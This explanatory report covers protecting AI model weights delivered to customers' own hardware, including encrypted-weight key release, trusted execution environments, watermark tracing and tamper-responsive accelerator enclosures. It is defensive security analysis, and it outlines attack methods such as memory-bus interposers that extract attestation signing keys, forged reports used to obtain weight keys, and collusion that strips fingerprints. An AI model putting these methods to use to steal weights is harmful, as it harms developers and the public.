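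Later measurements are no better. In 2024 Pengcheng Ren and colleagues tested a tool called DeMistify on 1,511 popular apps that keep models on the device, and it extracted and ran the models from 1,250 of them (83 per cent). This sample differs from the earlier one, so the figures do not show that protection got worse. They are evidence that encrypting a model in software gives little protection when the attacker controls the device. Most of these apps did not use tamper-responsive hardware, so the results are weaker evidence of what that hardware could achieve.

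### The chance of at least one leak

A developer could give every customer's hardware its own key, as IBM did with the 4758. A thief who extracted one key could not decrypt any other customer's file, but he would not need to, because every file decrypts to the same weights.

If *p* is the chance that one customer's copy leaks while the model still matters, and *N* is the number of customers, the chance that all the copies stay secret is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

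1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Chance of a leak per customer | 10 customers | 100 customers | 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 per cent | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A bank would probably be content with a device that protects its secret 99.9 per cent of the time. But a developer with 1,000 customers, each holding such a device, would have worse than even odds of keeping its model secret. To bring the chance of a leak down to 1 per cent, the developer would need *p*, the chance that any one device fails, to be about one in 100,000, which no manufacturer could demonstrate by testing.

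The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but they won't be, because customers will use the same few kinds of accelerator and so share the same flaws. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a flaw exposes every copy, and without that flaw no copy can leak. The chance of a leak is then 0.1 per cent however many customers there are, far below the formula's 63 per cent, so shared hardware doesn't always make the first leak more likely. But a class break can sharply raise *p* for every customer at once. After somebody publishes an attack that once needed a national laboratory, any customer's own engineers may be able to carry it out.

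Customers also differ in how likely a leak is. Suppose 999 customers each have a 0.01 per cent chance of a leak and one has a 20 per cent chance, perhaps because a hostile government controls it. The chance of at least one leak is about 28 per cent. Without that customer, it is 9.5 per cent. A thief who can choose where to attack will look for that customer. Choosing customers carefully may therefore protect the weights more than a better enclosure would, and it costs less.

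### Tomorrow's programme

Pay-TV operators could recover from a class break because they were always selling new broadcasts. Pirate cards stopped working after a key change, so their buyers could not watch next week's football match. Anderson explains that it was in operators' interest to let a pirate sign up many customers before cutting them off, because he would drive out rival pirates in the meantime and then lose his reputation.

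Changing the key after a leak can protect the next model, but not weights that a thief has already decrypted, just as revoking a player did nothing for old discs. The leaked model keeps its commercial value until better models are cheaply available, and it may remain useful for causing harm for longer. Sky could also survive losing 5 per cent of its revenue, whereas one complete copy of the weights gives a thief the whole model.

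In other respects, a model developer is better placed than a pay-TV operator. Pay-TV protection had to fit in a card costing a few dollars, while the owner of an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars could add a far more expensive enclosure. Pay-TV operators also had millions of anonymous subscribers, whereas a developer might have a few hundred customers it knows by name.

The entertainment and software industries mostly solved their problem by no longer giving customers the product. Games companies moved much of the logic to their own servers, software became a subscription, and streaming displaced pay-TV, which peaked in the United States at 75 per cent of households in 2008. AI developers already do the equivalent when they host their models, so a developer that also delivers encrypted weights takes on difficulties that these industries chose to escape.

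### Tracing a leaked copy

A developer that can't prevent every leak could try to trace leaks by hiding a different mark in each customer's copy, for example by changing a few weights too slightly to affect the answers. Unlike a broadcaster, which has to send everyone the same signal, a developer with 1,000 customers could mark each file separately and encrypt it under that customer's key. Tracks from Apple's iTunes store once contained a similar hidden code identifying the buyer, although some people in the industry believed the legal risk to honest customers reduced sales.

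Anderson explains that someone with several differently marked copies can compare them and remove the marks. The attack works better when more people cooperate. Suppose each copy has a random pattern of 1,000 zeros and ones. Two customers who compare files can find and scramble the roughly 500 places where their patterns differ, but they cannot find the other 500 or so. In those places the scrambled copy still matches both customers' patterns exactly, while it matches an innocent customer's in only about 250, so the developer can identify the pair. Each additional person halves the number of hidden places. Five people leave about 62, which is enough to identify them, but ten leave only about two. A pattern of 30,000 places would leave about 60 even against ten people, and a model with a trillion weights has room for it.

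A thief working alone can also try to damage the mark by changing the whole file. Anderson's students wrote Stirmark, a program that stretches and shifts an image too slightly to notice, and it defeated almost every image-marking scheme of its time. Rounding the weights to fewer digits or training the model further would alter a file in a comparable way, so a developer would have to show that its marks survive both. Anderson says it is still hard to design a mark that lasts once attackers know how the detector works. To prove its case in court, the developer might also have to disclose the secret key it used to place the marks, so it would need several keys.

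The developer can read these marks only if it obtains the leaked file, which is easy if someone posts the weights publicly. But a thief who keeps them on a private server, or only lets others query the model, never exposes the file. A mark also identifies the customer whose copy leaked, not the person who took it, who might be a dishonest employee, an outside hacker or a visiting technician. Developers could write contracts that make each customer liable for its copy, whoever took it. That would give a hospital or bank a strong reason to guard the machine, but not a customer that expected to be out of the courts' reach.

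## Releasing encrypted weights to approved customer hardware

Contracts and hidden marks help a developer only after a leak. To prevent one, the developer can keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine whose hardware and software it has approved. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a design for this, intended for both cloud providers and customers' own premises.

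Some methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered them too immature for running large AI models. The weights therefore have to be decrypted somewhere in the customer's machine. The design keeps the decrypted weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which even the machine's owner should be unable to read.

### From request to key

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, the open standard that Pogorelec describes, follows much the same sequence:

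1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the customer the encrypted file. The decryption key goes to a key broker, a service that releases keys under set conditions.
2. The customer's machine starts a loading program inside the TEE. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of that program, called a measurement, which changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The program asks for the key, and the broker replies with a challenge, a value that it will accept only once.
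4. The program creates a temporary pair of transport keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the TEE, can unlock it.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the challenge, the measurement and the public transport key. If the developer's conditions include a GPU, the GPU must supply signed evidence as well.
6. The broker checks the chip maker's certificates, the signature and the revocation lists. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the measurement is on the approved list.
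7. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weight key with the public transport key and sends it. The loading program unlocks the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The challenge stops a customer from reusing an old report, and the measurement exposes a modified program. The transport key protects against someone passing on another machine's genuine report, because they can't decrypt the broker's reply without the private key inside that machine.

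In a common variant, one key encrypts the weights, and the broker holds a second key that encrypts only the first. The developer can then replace the broker's key without re-encrypting a terabyte of weights.

### The 4758's signed history

IBM built an early form of attestation, which it called outbound authentication, into the 4758. Buyers loaded their own software after the card left the factory, so a bank or merchant dealing with a remote card needed to know what was running inside it.

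*Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* explains that each card received a root certificate in the factory and added a certificate for every significant change to its software. This record covered only IBM's firmware on the first model, but the second model extended it to the operating system and applications. Each configuration change also produced a new key pair, so a malicious program could not hide its presence or pose as the more trusted program it had replaced. The card could shorten the record only after deleting all the upper software and its secrets. An outside partner used the record to decide whether to trust the card.

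Modern TEEs sign a measurement of the software loaded at launch, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The IBM 4758 needed a longer record of its software because its secrets could outlast the program that created them. It also kept its signing key in memory that a circuit erased when it detected tampering, so opening the card should have destroyed its ability to sign. Server processors can sign measurements but lack this tamper circuit.

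### What the developer approves

The Weight Custody Manifest is a document that identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements and specifies the hardware evidence the broker must receive. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, explains that the developer and a custodian both sign the manifest, and that the custodian runs the broker. When Siddique ran the public example, the broker released a placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused to release it for a changed one.

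That example runs in one ordinary Python process with no protected hardware. The standard's 91 test cases also pass, but they check the logic against synthetic certificates and do not cryptographically verify GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers. The AMD and Intel servers were in the Azure and Google clouds, so those runs did not test a machine controlled by a customer who might attack it.

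An approved measurement shows which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. Siddique points out that an approved application can still contain a function that exports the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the loading program to only run the model, contain no secrets of its own, and have source code that every party can read. Each party can then build the program independently and compare the results to check that the finished program matches the source. Without this check, the customer must trust the program's builder with its data, and the developer must trust the builder with its weights.

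Approved software can also load a file that someone has altered. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) distinguishes attestation, which covers the machine, from provenance, which covers the origin of the weights and other files the machine loads. Microsoft wants the broker to check both before releasing anything. For a developer worried about theft, provenance matters most for the components that handle readable weights.

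### Where the broker runs

The broker can refuse a key only if the customer does not control it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations.

| Location of the broker | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider's key service | Convenient, with built-in support for TEEs | Someone who takes over an administrator's account could change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| A machine the developer owns | The cloud provider has no access to the key | The developer must build a secure broker and protect its network connection |
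| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE | Difficult to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

They read RAND's two highest security levels as requiring the last option. It suits a developer that runs its own servers and fears intruders or its own staff. On a customer's premises, however, the key is permanently in the customer's building, and the developer has no separate service that could refuse a request. A broker on the developer's own machine is therefore better for customers the developer has doubts about. The paper also suggests logging every release and, for especially risky models, keeping the broker offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

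The arrangement protects very little if the customer acts as custodian and runs the broker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever hosts the broker can technically decrypt the weights if only software rules prevent it.

### What the chip makers promise

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell confidential computing mainly as protection from software. An attacker who controls the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides a server among customers) should still be unable to read what is inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). In its review of Intel TDX 1.5, Google describes the main threat as a malicious or compromised host. TDX does not guarantee that the protected program will keep running, because the host can refuse to give it processor time.

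| Chip maker | What it says it protects | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Intel (TDX and SGX) | Running code and data, from the host's software and administrators | Partial secrecy for memory contents; attacks that read the memory connection are out of scope |
| AMD (SEV-SNP) | A virtual machine, from the host's software | Out of scope |
| NVIDIA (Confidential Computing) | Models, data, GPU memory and the links between chips | Probing memory inside the GPU's package is out of scope, according to an independent summary |

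NVIDIA makes the most relevant promise in *Confidential AI Solutions*, to protect models as well as GPU execution and memory on three generations of chips. The system encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. NVIDIA reports that protected models run at up to 98 per cent of their normal speed, so performance is not much of an obstacle.

The GPU can't use the weights until they are decrypted. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of personal notes on the system, explains that everything in the GPU's protected memory region is unencrypted. Most of that memory is in the same package as the GPU, which makes it much harder to reach than memory in a socket. The RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips, and NVIDIA encrypts the traffic to them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex, and difficult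 for outsiders to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct the architecture themselves, and they reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

Excluding physical attacks from the threat model makes sense in a cloud provider's guarded building, where the customer worries more about the provider's administrators than about someone tampering with the hardware. Researchers often exclude physical attacks too. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting the properties of large models, assumes that the GPU is trustworthy and excludes attacks on the memory connection and swapped GPUs. But physical attackers are the main threat to weights in a customer's own server room.

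### Encryption without an alarm

An HSM and a confidential server both keep readable secrets inside a boundary, but they respond differently when someone attacks that boundary with tools.

| | HSM such as the IBM 4758 | Server with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Readable secrets | Inside one sealed card | Inside the processor and GPU; the processor encrypts its external memory |
| Sensors around the boundary | Mesh, temperature, voltage and radiation | No enclosure that detects intrusion |
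| Response to an intrusion | Erases the keys | None |
| Signing key after an attack | Gone, if the sensors worked | May still work, possibly in the attacker's hands |

Like an HSM, the server could erase a small key instead of a large file. It already loses its memory encryption key when it restarts, but opening the case doesn't trigger a restart. Some proposals would add tamper-responsive enclosures around AI accelerators to address this.

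The Dallas DS5002FP, which Kuhn defeated in the 1990s, shows the risk of relying on memory encryption. *Tamper Resistance* explains that the chip's makers chose this method because many applications needed more memory than would fit in a small sealed package. AI accelerators have the same problem on a far larger scale. Each DS5002FP kept its own key in a battery-backed register. The chip also made meaningless memory requests to confuse anyone watching, and one version had a metal layer meant to erase the key if someone probed it.

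None of this stopped Kuhn, who attacked the memory outside the chip. He also opened a code lock that Germany's federal information security agency had provided as a challenge. Anderson and Kuhn stress that a stronger cipher would not have helped, because the chip ran whatever the memory returned. The chip could have rejected altered memory contents if it had attached a check value to them, and encrypting larger blocks would have made the search impractical.

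Today's processors encrypt memory in larger blocks of 16 bytes, each with about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values instead of the DS5002's 256. But the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted form while the key stays the same. Intel (2026) acknowledges in a technical paper that this gives only partial secrecy against physical attack. It protects data from someone who sees the memory once, such as a thief who removes it after a power cut, but not reliably from someone who can watch the contents change. An earlier Intel white paper had advertised TDX's defences against "limited forms" of physical attack on memory.

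Intel also offers a mode that adds a check value to each piece of memory, which partly protects against physical tampering. The check values take up space otherwise used to correct memory errors, so the machine becomes somewhat less reliable. Neither mode detects when an attacker restores old contents that were once valid.

### What researchers found in 2025

In 2025, researchers demonstrated three attacks showing that physical access to a server's memory was enough to defeat its confidential computing. Each attack used a device placed between the processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked against servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. *TEE.fail*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended the result to DDR5, which current servers use.

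SecurityWeek reports that the *TEE.fail* device costs under $1,000 in off-the-shelf parts. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes and requires both physical access and control of the operating system's core. An organisation that owns the server has both, whereas another customer sharing a cloud server would have neither. The equipment fits the budget RAND assigns to amateurs, although it took specialists to develop the method. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry association, aims to make such attacks by a machine's owner economically pointless, but equipment this cheap falls far short of that aim when the weights cost $100 million to train.

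Besides obtaining the contents of a protected program, the researchers extracted the key that signs attestation reports on Intel processors whose status was fully up to date. The attack also affected the GPU's protection, because NVIDIA's system builds on a TEE in the main processor. A workload could pass the GPU's attestation while running without protection.

For key release, the theft of a signing key is worse than the theft of one program's data, because all the broker's checks assume that only an intact processor can sign. An attacker who has the key can forge a report with a fresh challenge, an approved measurement and the attacker's own transport key, and the broker would then send the weight key to the attacker. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature does not show whether the signing key is still inside the hardware or an attacker has extracted it. OPAQUE refers its users to the research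 on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

AMD and Intel responded to the research on 28 October 2025. AMD announced no plans for mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel also left its position unchanged in its announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025). Both responses were consistent with the companies' documentation, so neither company had broken a promise about its products. Buyers may still have expected more protection. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticises exaggerated promises and misconceptions among the companies that use these products.

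According to Sakurai (2026) in *TEE Anchor*, a full fix requires a different encryption engine inside the processor. An earlier Intel system for consumer processors varied the encryption at every write and resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Intel suggests that software can vary its data each time it writes to memory, though this requires extra storage.

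Some failures in 2026 did not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their signing keys. Sardar (2026) documents how one way of linking attestation to a network connection failed in practice. Requesting attestation after the initial connection setup is expected to prevent that failure.

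### Vouching for whoever holds the machine

Nobody can repair the processors already in service, so the workarounds of 2026 aim to establish who has physical control of them. Ordinary attestation shows that a chip is genuine and what it is running, but not whether it is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's bench. Each processor has a unique identifier, and an organisation can sign a certificate containing that identifier for every machine it manages. The broker compares the identifier in the attestation report with the one in the certificate. Sakurai's version of this check added about 5 milliseconds.

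| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main restriction, according to Sakurai |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Intended for cloud providers; AMD only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel only |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of organisations, by majority vote | Costly registration, such as members visiting the machine |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Relies on that organisation's physical security |

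These checks help even against a stolen signing key, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the identifier of the processor it came from. Without a list of approved machines, a thief could extract a key from any compatible server, perhaps one bought second-hand, and request any customer's weights. Accepting only keys from registered machines limits this attack to people who can reach those machines.

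Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach an approved organisation's own machines. When customers hold the weights, the approved organisation is the customer, which has exactly that access. A certificate can confirm that a server belongs to a particular hospital, but not that the hospital has left the server's memory alone. Microsoft relies on physical controls to cover "what measurement cannot see", which raises the same problem because the customer runs those controls.

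A developer could require an independent operator to house and guard the customer's machine. The customer would have dedicated hardware, perhaps within its own country, and the operator would have no reason to want the weights. But the customer's data would leave its own building, so the customer would lose part of what it wanted. The arrangement would also mean trusting the operator's staff instead.

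### What revocation can do

A developer can stop future releases of the key by removing a measurement from the approved list, blocking one processor's identifier, or refusing all of a customer's requests.

Unless old measurements are removed, attackers might start a retired loading program with a known flaw and ask the broker for the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this as a serious risk whenever a developer replaces a flawed program. Chip makers also update the status of their processors when researchers disclose flaws, and Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the steps for restoring each platform's trusted status. This process works for flaws that an update can repair but offers little help against attacks that the maker has declared out of scope. It can also be slow, because someone has to report a compromised machine and wait for the chip maker to act. Sakurai therefore recommends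 that organisations keep their own revocation lists.

A developer can withdraw access from a machine that already holds the key only if the machine has to keep renewing its permission. Microsoft describes release as a renewable lease, which expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. The Weight Custody Manifest similarly requires a running program that fails to renew on time to stop serving the model and wipe its key. Siddique cautions that a state change in the reference software does not prove that the key is gone from real memory. To enforce the renewal deadline, the program also needs a clock the customer can't turn back.

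The length of the lease also affects honest customers. Suppose a lease lasts 24 hours and the machine renews it every hour. If the developer refuses to renew, the model stops within a day. If the customer's network fails, the machine has at least 23 hours left, so most faults cause no interruption. But a three-day network failure would stop the model for about two days, which would cost the customer $100,000 at $50,000 a day. A longer lease would prevent this, but it would also give a dishonest customer more time to use the model after the developer withdraws its approval.

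Sites with no network connection cannot renew their keys. Microsoft accepts that these sites cannot depend on live revocation and must check and enforce the rules locally. It would run risky operations there only on hardware that can protect the assets and supply acceptable evidence, and would otherwise postpone them. If a developer gave such a site a 90-day key, for example, the developer could not intervene for up to 90 days.

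No lease is short enough to prevent copying. A terabyte of readable weights takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A thief with a forged report needs even less time, because the encrypted file is already on the customer's disk and the thief only has to obtain the 32-byte key. A readable copy keeps working even if the developer blocks the processor, ends the contract and refuses to supply the next model.

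Revocation also depends on noticing the theft. The broker's log might help, for example if it showed key requests under one processor's identifier from two places, or far more requests than one machine should make. A careful thief who requested the key only once would look like any other customer. Revocation is most useful against customers who obey the protocol but whose permission has ended, because their contract expired or the export became illegal. It also stops them from learning more from the model's answers, which they could do without attacking the hardware.

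### Algorithms that may need replacing

Key release relies on cryptographic algorithms to encrypt the weights, wrap the key, protect the connection and sign the reports. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a breakthrough against any of these algorithms among the risks. Such a breakthrough could come from new mathematics, greater computing power or quantum computers. A developer should therefore build the system so that each algorithm can be replaced without redesigning the rest.

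A developer can update its broker and encrypt the next delivery differently, but it has to wait for the chip maker to change how a processor signs its reports. Changing the cipher doesn't protect encrypted files that someone has already copied. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief may store those files for years until a way to decrypt them appears.

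## Tamper-responsive enclosures for AI accelerators

Engineers have been proposing for several years to put AI accelerators in enclosures that detect and respond to intrusion, which confidential computing lacks. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019), Zhu, Hou and colleagues designed a tamper-resistant box that holds ordinary GPUs and a trusted controller and connects to a standard server. Their partial prototype, which did not include the box, slowed AI models by about 12 per cent in use and 10 per cent in training. They listed locks, protective layers and self-destruct circuits as mature techniques that a manufacturer could add.

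Petrie and Aarne examine the box in more detail in their 2025 report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). They mainly want to let AI developers prove how they use their accelerators without revealing trade secrets. For example, a developer could show a foreign government that a training run stayed within an agreed limit. A small "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator and signs statements about what the accelerator does, and the enclosure keeps the owner from interfering with that processor. A second use is protecting weights and other confidential data from thieves.

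Verifying a treaty and protecting model weights require enclosures of different strength. A thief may need to tamper with only one accelerator to steal a model, whereas a government would have to tamper with many to cheat on a treaty, so seals and random inspections might be enough to catch it. Petrie and Aarne's development plan therefore begins with a tamper-evident enclosure, which they estimate would take 2 to 10 person-years to adapt from existing methods. They give tamper resistance a lower priority, partly because they expect companies to develop it commercially to protect model weights. A developer that wants secure enclosures for its customers may therefore be unable to rely on flexHEG to produce them.

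### Heat

The IBM 4758's sealed package trapped heat and limited the speed of the parts inside, even though the card had only a 486 processor and its type of slot supplied at most 25 watts. NVIDIA's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts.

A simple formula shows why nobody can wrap such a chip in the 4758's materials. When heat flows through a flat layer, the temperature difference between its two sides is

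Δ*T* = *P* × *t* / (*k* × *A*)

where *P* is the heat in watts, *t* the thickness of the layer, *A* its area and *k* how well the material conducts heat. Ordinary epoxy has a *k* of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. For a layer 1 mm thick over a chip package of 50 square centimetres, 1,200 watts would require a difference of 1,200 °C. A layer a tenth as thick, made of a material that conducts 25 times better, would need less than 5 °C, but it would also have to contain a sensing mesh.

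Petrie and Aarne therefore consider putting the cooler inside the enclosure as well. An air-cooled machine needs openings for air, which they suggest filling with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the box. They also suggest using radio signals to check that the foam keeps its shape. In the published experiments, however, a running fan disturbed radio sensing the most.

Liquid cooling is a cleaner solution. Pipes could pass through the wall behind a similar barrier, or the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the box and pass its heat to a second liquid at the wall. The wall can be much larger than the chip, and if the same 1,200 watts were spread over half a square metre, they would cross 1 mm of epoxy with a temperature difference of only 12 °C. However, a closed loop may need a pump inside a box that no technician can open.

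### Cables

Large models are spread over several accelerators, so each accelerator also needs fast connections to the others. NVIDIA's H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, the company's direct link between accelerators. At that speed, a terabyte of weights would pass through an unencrypted cable in a little over a second, and an attacker could record it without breaching the enclosure.

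Everything that leaves the box therefore has to be encrypted inside it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte. For NVLink the calculation is

900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 3 per cent

of the H100's computing capacity. Encrypting its connection to the rest of the server would take about 0.5 per cent, and encrypting the traffic between the processor and its main memory about 11 per cent. These are rough figures, and dedicated circuits might do better. They favour a boundary that encloses the memory along with the processor.

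Encryption also doesn't completely isolate accelerators from one another. To save effort, the flexHEG design gives each sender one key for all its recipients. An attacker who opened one enclosure could use the keys in it to read traffic from every accelerator that sends data there, including traffic meant for other recipients.

### Repairs and the size of the box

IBM decided that no one could safely return an erased 4758 to service, and a sealed accelerator would raise the same problem more often. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) uses figures from the training of Meta's Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 96 a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. This probably overstates the need for repairs, because Meta attributed only 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware, and a restart may have fixed many of those.

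The table below assumes that one interruption in ten requires someone to open the box and that the hardware runs continuously for four years. The sizes are those of NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators with two on each board and four in each tray.

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Expected repairs in four years | What one successful break-in exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | 0.07 | One accelerator's share of the model |
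| Board | 2 | 0.14 | Two shares |
| Tray | 4 | 0.28 | Four shares |
| Rack | 72 | 5 | Probably the whole model |
| Building | All of them | Depends on the site | Every model on the site |

Larger boxes are quicker to design because they don't have to fit around a particular chip and can follow standard rack dimensions. A box around the chip itself is harder to attack, and the manufacturer can install it early in the supply chain. Tampering with circuits at that scale would probably require equipment such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material on a chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest nesting one boundary inside another to make it harder for an attacker to bring such tools near the chip.

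The alternative to repairing a rack is to seal in spare accelerators. On the table's assumptions, ten spares would let about 97 per cent of racks last four years. But they would increase the number of accelerators by 14 per cent, far above the 1 to 2 per cent extra cost that Petrie and Aarne already consider a burden. Spares are also harder to use in networks such as Google's, where accelerators form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes around it.

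Small enclosures have an advantage specific to weights, because a model can be split among several of them. Suppose a one-terabyte model is split across five accelerators that hold 200 gigabytes each, and each accelerator has a key only to its own part. A thief would have to open all five boxes undetected. If each box independently misses 10 per cent of attacks, the chance of success on the first attempt is 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 10 for a single large box. However, a customer with 20 copies of the model could keep trying, and would have about an even chance of collecting all five parts unless the developer noticed the erased boxes and stopped sending keys. Someone who knew a reliable way past the sensors would need to open only five boxes.

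### Erasing keys or disabling the chip

Petrie and Aarne match the tamper response to what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants confidential data, the enclosure should erase the data and keys, though the accelerator may still work afterwards.

Erasing the keys does not stop an owner who wants to use the accelerator's computing power without following the rules. A government that openly abandoned a treaty could remove the guarantee processor, ignore the lost keys and keep training. To prevent this, the enclosure would permanently disable the accelerator before the owner could get around the rules. Proposals include an electrical surge, one-time fuses throughout the chip, and reactive material on its surface. The fuses require the chip designer's cooperation, whereas a manufacturer could add a surge circuit to existing products.

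A third possibility is an envelope that supplies the key that decrypts the accelerator's firmware, as in B-TREPID. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain the decrypted firmware only once to unlock every device, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

A developer that only wants to protect its weights therefore doesn't need to destroy a customer's hardware, but it does need to know about the erasure so that nobody can alter the accelerator and put it back into use. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal and that someone investigate when the signal stops.

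Petrie and Aarne want false triggers to be rare, though they set no figure. But they also suggest a network of sensors that can each set off the response, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one of them. If an enclosure had 20 such sensors and each triggered falsely once in 1,000 years, the enclosure would trigger falsely about once in 50 years. Nearly 8 per cent of such enclosures would do so within four years.

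At $30,000 per accelerator, each false trigger that disabled the chips would cost $120,000 for a tray or $2.16 million for a rack. A customer with only one rack would also lose access to the model until a replacement arrived.

### The best enclosures on sale

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices rated level 4 under FIPS 140, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of them, though they mention that the older IBM 4758 was broken through its banking software. Neither company has published much about its sensors, so outsiders have little basis for judging how the designs could be adapted to a hot accelerator.

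Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they could not estimate the cost per device. They also mention rumours that the US government has more advanced designs. The cost per device matters for a treaty because a cheating government would have to defeat thousands of devices. For protecting weights, the cost of the first successful attack matters more, and the strongest attackers RAND considers have up to $1 billion to spend on a single operation.

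### Guarding the building

If a strong state can defeat the enclosure, the developer can try to keep the state's agents away from it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, works on how AI developers could reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the measures that take longest to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

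Thiergart and colleagues would keep the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", each in a single building and cut off from outside networks. The buildings would follow US standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with continuous walls and shielding against electromagnetic eavesdropping. Anyone entering would pass through two interlocking doors, and two specially vetted people would have to be present at all times. Inside, only approved and signed code could run on systems that use the weights.

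They designed these rules for AI companies' own sites. A customer could meet some of them.

| SL5 measure | On a customer's premises |
|---|---|
| Hardened, shielded rooms | Feasible, at the customer's expense |
| Two vetted people present | They would be the customer's staff, unless the developer supplied one |
| The organisation's own security chief approves the site | The customer would be approving itself |
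| No outside network connection | Feasible, but the developer could not check the machines or renew keys remotely |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Useful if the limiter is inside an enclosure the customer cannot open |
| Accelerators with encrypted links and tamper protection | Depends on chip makers, as it does everywhere |

The limit on outgoing data is one of the more promising measures to borrow. At 1 megabit a second, sending a terabyte out takes about 93 days. If a token is about four bytes of text, the same connection carries around 31,000 tokens a second, enough for several hundred people reading answers at once. The limit would frustrate a hacker who had taken over the server's software, but it would not stop a customer who read the weights directly from the hardware.

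Thiergart and colleagues also want tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds confidential data in readable form, including its computing cores, and would let each organisation choose the sensors and responses according to its own risks. Current products fall short. Their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. Buyers have to request the missing protections years ahead, because the chip maker must design them in before manufacturing begins. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

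A developer that can't control the customer's staff might bring in outside observers. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending attestation to an entire data centre and combining it with tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access. The forum post *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs* argues that a guarded site could use boxes that technicians can open for repairs, as long as someone notices a breach. It assumes that a thief would need months to make use of stolen GPUs. That is reasonable for computing power, but a terabyte of weights can be copied in minutes. To protect weights, a camera would have to trigger erasure automatically, which would make broken cameras another source of false triggers.

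### Prototypes and funding

The *flex HEGs memo* (July 2024), an early outline of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), included a compliance processor and a clock protected by tamper detection. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant programme, then invited proposals for prototypes in its *Application Announcement*. *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants of $1,229,000 for the engineering company Amodo Design and $778,000 for the Security Layers Project at a company called Earendil. These two grants, the largest known for this work, total about $2 million. Petrie and Aarne think a full project to develop flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million.

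An existing prototype measures an accelerator's power use, which helps to verify its workload but does not protect it from a thief. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the Security BSides conference in Las Vegas, reports eight trials with small explosive charges on NVIDIA GPUs. Four trials destroyed the chip, while the others knocked it loose, left it intact or had no clear effect.

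The speaker argued that destruction gives a stronger guarantee than zeroization. However, the trials did not include tamper sensors, so they did not test how a complete system would respond to an intruder. Permits, safe handling and transport were also left for future work.

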